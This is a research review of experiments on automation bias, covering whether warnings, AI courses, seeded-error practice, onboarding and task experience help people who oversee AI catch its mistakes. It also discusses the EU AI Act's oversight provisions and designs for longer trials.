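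Warned people would have done better to ignore the AI. Over all 60 pictures, they were wrong about 6% of the time when using it, compared with about 3% for people working alone and 17% for the AI itself. On the pictures the AI got wrong, warned people made errors 32% of the time, eight times the rate of people working alone. The AI did help on the pictures with the opposite mix of colours, where it cut errors from 13% to 5%.

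This also limits what the experiments can show about correct advice. The warnings hardly changed how often people erred when the AI was right, as one would want from a good warning. But most people could see the right answer for themselves, so someone who distrusted correct advice would usually still have answered correctly. Recchia and colleagues' participants, who knew almost nothing about Lojban or surgery, would have been more likely to err if they rejected correct advice.

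People may also know that an AI makes mistakes and still follow it. In the first experiment, the students who had read nothing about errors followed the AI's wrong advice most, yet they later estimated its error rate at 22%, closer to the true 17% than either informed group's estimate. In the third, more than four in five people with the AI said they had noticed errors in its advice. Even if everyone else had followed the AI on all ten faulty pictures, they would account for only about half the errors on those pictures, so the rest must have come from people who said they had noticed the AI's mistakes.

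Each task took about 15 minutes, and participants read the warning once, just before starting. An overseer who sees the same warning every day for months may stop reading it, as many developers do with permission requests. Other experiments have also found warnings ineffective. Vicente and Matute cite a 2023 study by Vered and colleagues in which participants knew that the AI's advice was not always correct and that they could contradict it, but still followed its incorrect recommendations.

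### More checking and better decisions

A warning might fail because people ignore it, or because they check more but still miss the mistakes. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) measured checking and decision quality separately. Participants chose job applicants using a dashboard that summarised an AI system's analysis of the candidates. Some participants learned that the system could make errors, some that they were responsible for the decision, and others received only general information.

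Participants who had learned about system errors checked more and rated their own decisions more highly. Those who had learned that they were responsible did neither. This surprised Kupfer and colleagues, because an earlier flight simulator study had found that responsibility for overall performance reduced automation bias.

Participants who checked more also chose more suitable applicants. This doesn't show that warning people improves their decisions by making them check more, because the experiment assigned people to read about errors, not to check more. Conscientious or capable participants may have both checked more and chosen better. The paper's abstract reports no corresponding improvement in the applicants chosen by people who had read about errors. Vicente and Matute cite the experiment among those that leave it unclear whether such information protects decisions from bad advice.

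A warning could also visibly change what people do but improve their decisions too little for a trial to notice. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the correlation between checking and decision quality is 0.3, and that a warning raises checking by 0.4 standard deviations. Even if the correlation exists entirely because checking improves decisions, the warning would improve them by only 0.12 standard deviations (0.3 × 0.4). A trial would need about 1,100 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting this.

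People's higher opinion of their own decisions could be harmful if it isn't justified. An overseer who feels thorough after opening a few extra pages may be less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion.

Kupfer and colleagues describe another flight-simulator study that comes closer to training people about their own bias. Some participants learned what automation bias is and were encouraged to verify the system's advice. They performed better than both the control group and participants who were only prompted to verify, which suggests that the explanation helped beyond the instruction alone. One possible reason is that people take a bare instruction to verify as routine caution, whereas those who know how people are misled have a reason to recheck advice that seems obviously right.

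The same study found that two-person crews were as subject to automation bias as individuals, so adding a second overseer is not a dependable substitute for training. But pilots in a flight simulator can check an automated message against their instruments, while someone judging an AI's legal argument may have nothing comparable to check, even if they know all about automation bias.

### Physicians who had taken a 20-hour course

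*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour AI course. The course covered what language models can do, how to write prompts for them and how to evaluate their answers critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to read recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians had access to its unaltered recommendations, which the researchers treated as error-free. For the other half, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

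Three physicians marked the diagnoses, reasoning and proposed next steps without knowing which group each answer came from. The group with error-free advice scored 84.9% and the group with flawed advice 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the scores cover all six cases and the groups did equally well on the three without errors, the flawed advice lowered scores on the other three by about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the flawed advice was probably larger.

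All 44 physicians had taken the 20-hour AI course, and errors in AI advice still lowered their scores. The trial can't show whether the course reduced the loss, because it didn't include untrained physicians who received the same flawed advice. They might have lost 28 points overall instead of 14, or they might have lost the same.

The 14-point difference also measures automation bias less directly than the trial's conclusion implies, because the trial compared flawed advice with good advice rather than with no advice. A physician who recognised all three errors and ignored those recommendations could still score lower than one in the other group, because she would have had to solve those cases unaided while the other physician had correct help.

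An earlier trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, also from Pakistan, gives an idea of how large this effect could be. Physicians without a language model scored 42.6% in that trial. If physicians scored 84.9% on three cases with good advice and 42.6% on three cases where they ignored bad advice, they would average about 64%. The group with flawed advice did better than that, but this doesn't show that nobody was misled, because the people and possibly the difficulty of the cases differed between the trials. A third group working on the same cases without AI would separate the harm done by bad advice from the loss of good advice.

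That earlier trial can't show the effect of training either, because all 58 of its physicians had received AI training. After adjustment, those who could also use a language model scored 27.5 points higher than those who could not. The paper says this underlines the need for AI education, but the two groups differed in access to a model, not in education. The model working alone scored 11.5 points higher than the trained physicians who could consult it, so on average those physicians would have done better on these cases by copying its answers.

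A follow-up, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested cues that could be added to such training. Its 72 physicians, all of whom had AI training, diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained deliberate errors in three cases. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light. Three language models from different families produced the ratings. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

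The trial didn't test the general figure and the traffic light separately, though they help in very different ways. The figure gives average accuracy, similar to the information in Vicente and Matute's first experiment, and doesn't identify which recommendations to doubt. The traffic light does, so a physician could benefit by following it without examining the recommendation herself. If the light was responsible for the gain, the physicians may have moved some of their trust from one AI system to three others, and an error that all three missed would get a reassuring colour.

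Medical schools have begun teaching the subject earlier. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year students heard a lecture on AI's abilities and limits and then worked with a chatbot. To measure the lecture's effect, a school could give it to a random half of the students before the exercise and to the rest afterwards. This would provide an untrained comparison group while still teaching everyone.

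### Cadets and civilians

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared people with and without a form of AI education, but didn't assign the education at random. They tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, where all cadets learn some basics of AI and of working with it. The comparison group was 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or younger and with some university education.

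Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. An AI or a human analyst then usually gave advice, which was randomly right or wrong, and participants could change their answer. On the easier questions with AI advice, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. By the paper's count, the two groups rejected right advice about equally often, in 44.4% and 45.1% of trials.

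Training appears to have reduced acceptance of wrong advice without reducing acceptance of right advice, as good training should, but the figures for right advice probably don't measure rejection. The cadets answered five easy questions each, 1,180 in total, and about 44% came with AI advice. That makes about 520, close to the 516 in the paper's analysis, which therefore seems to include questions on which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right and kept her answer after the AI confirmed it would count as having rejected correct advice. Schemmer and colleagues' measures avoid this by leaving out cases of agreement.

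The difference on wrong advice is better supported, but it may have little to do with AI. In the practice rounds, the cadets identified 77% of aircraft correctly and the public 52%, about the rate expected from guessing. People who are guessing have no good reason to prefer their own answers to the AI's. The difference remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, but five practice questions are a rough measure of skill.

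The cadets were also mostly men, all attended one highly selective institution, and took the test in 2025, three years after the public did. In the paper's statistical model, people with more knowledge and experience of AI were no less likely to follow its wrong advice, which is some evidence that AI education did not make the difference. Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' training probably helped, but acknowledge they can't prove it.

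One result does fit what a course might teach. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was described as still being tested. For the public, the figures were almost the same (11.7% and 11.4%). It is useful for overseers to ask how well a system has been tested, but they still won't know from this which of a well-tested system's answers are wrong.

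### What European law asks for

The European Union's AI Act treats awareness of automation bias as part of human oversight. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine Article 14 as it stood that year. The article requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems, to supply them in a way that enables overseers "to remain aware" of a possible tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much. Laux and Ruschemeier know of no earlier EU provision that explicitly mentions a cognitive bias. Automation bias is the only one the Act names, so the Act does not mention confirmation bias, which Recchia and colleagues suspected in their freelancers.

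Article 4 concerns AI literacy more generally. Its amended text, in effect since 27 July 2026, requires providers and deployers (the organisations that use AI systems) to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among their staff (quoted by the business website 9am.works, 2026). These organisations do not have to guarantee any particular level of literacy in any individual, but AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) stresses that taking measures is still mandatory.

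The same amendments delayed the obligations for high-risk systems, including those in Article 14. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, the delay is 16 months for the sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as education and asylum, and 12 months for AI in regulated products. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) puts the new deadlines in 2027 and 2028. This leaves time to find out what kind of awareness changes behaviour before companies have to provide it.

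The existing evidence supports using warnings as an easy precaution but not relying on them. Vicente and Matute's warnings sometimes reduced errors and had no visible downside, although the task made one unlikely. In Vicente and Matute's third experiment, people who had read the warning still followed the AI into many mistakes they would almost never have made alone.

Those warnings also told people only that AI can be wrong, whereas Article 14 of the Act calls for overseers to be aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it. Someone can know that AI makes mistakes and still believe that only other people over-rely on it. The flight-simulator study is the closest evidence on whether learning about one's own bias helps, but it combined the explanation with encouragement to verify. This is enough reason to test such instruction with modern AI systems, but weak evidence that it works.

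Laux and Ruschemeier also see a problem in placing the duty to enable awareness on the provider, because automation bias occurs at the deployer. A hospital decides how many cases its radiologists review in an hour, and a school decides whether its teachers may spend time disputing a grade. The Act separately requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, but even a provider that explains automation bias perfectly cannot give those people time to check.

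Awareness is also difficult to enforce. Proving that automation bias affected a decision requires knowing what the right decision was, and Laux and Ruschemeier point out that this is hard or impossible for many decisions. They suggest that the technical standards now being written for the Act should refer to current research on how people work with AI, and that both providers and deployers should be accountable. Such a standard could require deployers to mix cases with known answers into their overseers' ordinary work, and to record how many wrong outputs the overseers accept and how many right ones they reject.

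## Trials of practice with AI errors and feedback

An overseer can be experienced in three ways. She may be good at the underlying task, such as reading mammograms, she may have used a particular AI tool for a long time, or she may have seen the tool fail and later learned that it failed.

Skill at the task, long use of the tool and seeing it fail could each change how people use it, but for different reasons. Skilled users can compare their own opinion with the AI's. Long-term users learn where the evidence is and how to check it quickly, but if the tool keeps being right, they also learn that checking is a waste of time. Users who see failures learn what a mistake looks like and what can happen when they skip a check. The fact-checkers in Jain and colleagues' trial improved over successive waves, but the trial could not show which sort of experience had helped them.

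People who use a good tool in ordinary work see few of its mistakes. Suppose an AI is right 98% of the time and an overseer reviews 50 of its answers a day. On average, she reviews five wrong answers in a five-day week. If she catches 40% of them and nobody tells her about the others, she learns of two, both of which she could already spot.

### Meeting failures in training

Dietrich Manzey and colleagues in Berlin tested whether people need to experience a tool's failures or whether hearing about them is enough. Their participants supervised the simulated life-support system of a spacecraft. When something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm, named the fault and proposed a repair. Participants could check the diagnosis by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and graphs. The aid could miss a fault or name the wrong one.

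In work that Manzey, Bahner and Hüper published in 2006 and 2008, some operators saw an automated aid give wrong diagnoses during training, while others were only told that failures might occur. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reports that those who had seen wrong diagnoses checked later ones more thoroughly. It is less clear whether they were also less likely to follow a wrong diagnosis. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2012) reports that about a fifth of participants in the 2008 experiment did so. The experiment had 24 participants, so that is about five people, too few to compare the two kinds of training.

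Bahner and colleagues then studied the other kind of failure, in which the aid overlooks faults. For half of their participants, the aid overlooked two of the ten faults in training, and the experimenter told them afterwards how many faults they had detected. The other half trained with an aid that never failed. Both groups had read that the aid might fail and that they should cross-check. In the test that followed, the aid overlooked two faults and finally gave a wrong diagnosis.

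| | Met overlooked faults in training | Only told about failures |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while no alarm was on | 19.1 | 14.4 |
| Failed to notice the first overlooked fault | 18% | 80% |
| Failed to notice the second overlooked fault | 18% | 22% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | 74% across both groups | 74% across both groups |

Experiencing faults that the aid missed made people watch the system more closely when no alarm was on. It made no measurable difference to how thoroughly they checked the aid's diagnoses, or to how many of them followed the wrong one. The 2006 results showed the reverse, with operators who had experienced wrong diagnoses checking diagnoses more but not watching more closely when no alarm was on. Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should include every kind of failure the tool can produce. Each group had only about a dozen people, so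 a modest carry-over from one kind of failure to the other could have gone undetected.

The told-only group also caught up quickly. They seem to have learned about as much from overlooking one fault during the test as the others had from the training.

The simulated aid could fail in two ways, and practice with one did not measurably protect people from the other. This is discouraging for oversight of AI models, because a language model can fail in many more ways. For example, a rater who has practised on invented quotations might still accept a genuine quotation taken out of context.

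### One early mistake

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* and *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) both report a larger experiment on the effect of a single failure. All 88 engineering students had learned to diagnose faults without the aid and had passed a test. They had also been told that the aid was very reliable but not perfect, and that they should always check its diagnoses. For half of them, the aid's first diagnosis of the session was wrong. It then gave five or twenty correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one.

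| Correct diagnoses before the final wrong one | Followed the wrong one, no early mistake | Followed the wrong one, after an early mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (half an hour) | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 (two hours) | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Total | 9 of 44 (20%) | 2 of 44 (5%) |

This is the best evidence here that experiencing a failure protects people better than a warning alone, because everyone was warned. The overall difference is statistically significant, though a stricter test than the paper's puts the p-value only just below 0.05. Almost all of the difference comes from the half-hour sessions, and after two hours the groups differed by one person. The numbers are too small to show that the protection wore off, but they give little reason to think it lasted.

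In the two-hour sessions, people who had encountered the aid's early mistake opened 97.4% of the readings they needed to verify a correct diagnosis, compared with 92.0% for the others, and the gap persisted throughout. Their trust in the aid fell sharply after the mistake and then partly recovered, but their checking did not decline correspondingly as trust returned.

People who open all the evidence can still miss what it means. Of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis, five had opened every reading that contradicted it. Four of those five could not correctly recall what they had seen, and three of them remembered a normal nitrogen flow when it was far too low. The researchers call this looking but not seeing. In an earlier experiment in the same paper, 18 of 42 people with the aid followed a wrong diagnosis, and 11 of those 18 had opened everything they needed. Those who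 caught the mistake had spent longer on each reading.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, concluded that automation bias affects both novices and experts and that training or instructions cannot prevent it. The experiment with 88 students is compatible with this if "prevent" means "eliminate", since two people who had met an early mistake still followed the later one.

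A separate experiment with a similar simulation tested 45 people a week after training. Those who had trained with an aid that overlooked faults were still very likely to accept its wrong diagnoses, so the lesson did not generalize any better after a week's delay.

### Putting known mistakes into real work

In the spacecraft simulation, people learned of their mistakes almost at once, because the alarm stayed red if they approved the wrong repair. A rater who approves a false statement from a chatbot gets no such signal, so somebody has to tell her that she made a mistake.

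An organisation can do this by mixing seeded errors into the overseer's ordinary work. Airport software similarly inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags, then tells the screener whether she noticed them. If the overseer with 250 answers a week received one seeded error a day, revealed after she had decided, she would learn about seven mistakes a week instead of two.

Training can show people too many AI errors. An overseer who sees a mistake in every fifth answer may conclude that the AI is much worse than it is and start overruling correct answers. Bahner and colleagues used roughly that rate in training, but they counted only overlooked faults and wrong diagnoses as errors, so their results don't show whether the training made people reject correct diagnoses. An unnecessary check in their simulation also took only a few seconds, whereas rereading a court file or a long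 program takes much longer.

People who seed errors can only use kinds of mistake they already know about. If practice helps mainly with the kinds it includes, an overseer could score very well on seeded errors and still miss a fault that nobody has seen before.

### Teaching people where a model fails

An AI's mistakes often cluster in certain kinds of case, and an overseer who knows which kinds could concentrate on them. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) designed a short course, which they call onboarding, to teach people to recognize these cases. They assume that a person facing a new case remembers similar ones and does what worked then, or follows her old habits if nothing similar comes to mind.

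Their program chooses the teaching examples from cases with known answers:

1. It labels each case according to whether the person or the AI is more likely to be right.
2. It looks for the example that would most improve the pair's accuracy if the person applied its lesson to all sufficiently similar cases. A setting controls how many of those similar cases must call for the same lesson.
3. It adds this example to the course and repeats the search, taking account of what the person should already have learned.

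In the course, people answer each example with the AI's help and find out whether they and the AI were right. They then see what similar cases have in common and write down in their own words when to trust the AI.

In the trial, online workers answered questions about short texts. About half of those who took the course correctly worked out where the AI tended to fail, and they performed better than those who didn't work this out. This doesn't show that the course caused the difference, because people who can work out where an AI tends to fail may also be better at answering questions.

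Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, compared people who took such a course with people who did not. They also used software to find the rule, which people previously had to find themselves. A program groups similar cases, and a language model describes each group in words. The program then searches for counterexamples, such as a case that fits the description but lies outside the group, and the language model uses them to revise its description.

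The program also accounts for people's habits. Before designing the course, the researchers recorded when untrained people used the AI's answer and how accurate people were without it. In an invented example, people alone are right about 80% of the time on night-time images, and the AI about 60%. Untrained people use the AI's answer half the time, whether or not it is right, so they score 70%. The rule "ignore the AI at night" would raise their score to 80%. If a fifth of all images were night scenes, overall accuracy would rise by two points. If people already ignored the AI at night, the rule wouldn't improve accuracy, so the program would leave it out.

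People who took the course were 5.2% more accurate than those who did not when looking for traffic lights in blurred or noisy images. The course had no effect on multiple-choice exam questions, and showing people the program's recommendations without the course made them less accurate on those questions. Everyone also saw a summary of how well people and the AI performed, so the course's benefit on the traffic-light task went beyond what the summary provided.

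The difference may arise because people can see at a glance whether an image is dark, but may find it much harder to tell whether an exam question belongs to a group on which the model does badly. Most text that overseers review is more like the exam questions than the images.

Even when onboarding works, it teaches a narrower skill than oversight. Mozannar and colleagues give people rules for when to use the AI's answer and when to ignore it, and leave a third option, working through the case with the AI's help, to later research. A person who follows the rules perfectly learns when to stop relying on the AI but not how to find the flaw in a particular answer. A new version of the model may also fail on different kinds of cases, which would require new data and a new course.

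### Skill at the underlying task

Researchers can study task skill in doctors because hospitals employ them at every stage of training. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions, some of them wrong, that supposedly came from an AI. Two studies from 2026 addressed a similar question with fewer people or fewer decisions.

In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents in Turkey 15 invented breast-imaging cases. Ten residents were in their first three years, and the other ten were more advanced and had completed a placement in breast radiology. Each case came with an estimated risk of cancer that was either about right or badly wrong. The residents chose what to do next, such as a biopsy or routine screening.

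In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 21 clinicians and trainees to read four real case histories each, two of them with an AI's suggestion, and decide whether to refer each child for an autism evaluation.

| Share of correct decisions | Less experienced: right advice | Less experienced: wrong advice | More experienced: right advice | More experienced: wrong advice |
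|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammogram ratings (Dratsch and colleagues) | 79.7% | 19.8% | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Breast-imaging management (Dusunceli Atman and colleagues) | 77.3% | 45.3% | 90.7% | 89.3% |
| Autism referral (Leroy and colleagues) | 68.8% | 0% | 56.3% | 66.7% |

In all three studies, experienced people did better than inexperienced ones when the advice was wrong, but the size of their advantage varied widely. Very experienced radiologists in the mammogram study still lost 37 percentage points, while the advanced residents lost about one.

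The tasks may explain this. The residents read descriptions of the findings instead of looking at images, so somebody had already done the hard part of seeing what was there. The wrong risk estimates were also off by at least 33 percentage points, and someone who knows that the described lump is probably cancer will find a low estimate absurd. The residents' confidence in the estimates fits this explanation. On a five-point scale, the advanced group's median fell from 5 for right estimates to 1 for wrong ones, while the early group's fell only from 4 to 3. Experience may best protect people from AI mistakes when the evidence is clear and the mistake is large.

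The autism figures add almost no evidence, because the 0% comes from four decisions and the 66.7% from six. If experience made no difference, a gap at least that large would still appear about 8% of the time. Leroy and colleagues report a significant interaction between training and the correctness of the advice, but their test treats every decision as independent, even though each clinician made several. Trained clinicians did slightly better with wrong advice than with right advice. Leroy and colleagues interpret this as a healthy scepticism that can go too far, but it could as easily be chance. In one of the two cases with wrong advice, the researchers also failed to remove a sentence that gave away the child's diagnosis.

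As in the trial of AI-trained physicians, comparing right with wrong advice overstates the harm. The table has no figures for people working without AI, either for the mammogram ratings or for the residents' decisions. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, judges that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or weak designs, and does not establish how large or lasting the harm is.

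The advanced residents had seen more breast cases, but they were also older, had got through the early years of a demanding programme and may have felt freer to disagree. Because experience was not randomly assigned, any of these differences could have helped them resist wrong advice. Hospitals could learn more from the placements they already run. If all residents must spend a few months in breast radiology, a hospital could randomly choose who goes first, then test everyone when half have finished.

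In the earlier of the two spacecraft experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, all participants received the same practice in diagnosing faults and were randomly assigned to work with or without an aid. Without the aid, 13 of 14 correctly identified a fault that the aid got wrong. With it, only 24 of 42 avoided the aid's mistake. The other 18 had evidently received enough training to diagnose the fault but did not use it once the aid had offered an answer, so more practice at the task alone might not have helped them.

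### Following people over repeated use

A trial that lasts an afternoon cannot show whether people grow careless, get better at using a tool or lose skills they no longer practise. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of AI or other algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with such changes. It defines four effects, all measured at the same point in time. The table illustrates them with invented scores for doctors after 200 cases. In this example, doctors who have never had the AI score 70%.

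| Effect | Comparison | Invented scores | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | AI for the first time now, against never | 78% and 70% | +8 |
| Habituation | AI all along, against AI for the first time now | 74% and 78% | −4 |
| Global | AI all along, against never | 74% and 70% | +4 |
| Skilling | AI until now and then removed, against never | 66% and 70% | −4 |

The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. Reporting only the four-point gain would hide the loss of half the original benefit. It would also hide the loss of skill, which matters because an overseer needs an independent opinion to notice when the AI is wrong.

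Some evidence suggests that such losses happen. Sánchez cites a study in which doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before their clinics began using AI routinely, and in 22.4% afterwards. But the study compared two periods without random assignment, and other things may have changed between them. In the spacecraft simulation, people who used the aid kept getting faster at diagnosing faults by hand. Only those whose aid also carried out the repairs showed signs of getting worse at controlling the system themselves, and that evidence was weak.

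To measure all four effects, Wang and Baiocchi propose randomly assigning some people to have the AI throughout and some never to have it. Others would start or stop using it at different, randomly chosen times. Many trials instead show each doctor the AI for a random half of her patients. If using the AI changes how she works, it also changes her decisions about the other half, so those decisions no longer show how she would have done had she never used it. Wang and Baiocchi's method covers tools that stay fixed and recommend a single decision, which excludes many uses of language models, though they argue the same concepts apply.

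A trial of failure practice could use this approach. It would randomly assign people to practise with an AI that sometimes fails or, for the same amount of time, with one that doesn't. It would test them after a day, a month and six months, giving some people the kind of mistake used in practice and others a new kind. It would also count how many correct outputs each group rejected.

Each test also teaches the people who take it, as it did for the told-only group in the experiment by Bahner and colleagues. A given kind of failure can surprise a person only once, so the researchers would need different people for each test date. If practice cut the share who follow a wrong answer from 20% to 5%, as an early mistake did in the experiment with 88 students, a trial would need about 75 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Three dates, two kinds of mistake and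 two kinds of practice make twelve groups, or about 900 people. An employer that trains new overseers every month could recruit them gradually, choosing at random which kind of practice each newcomer gets and when she meets her first seeded error.
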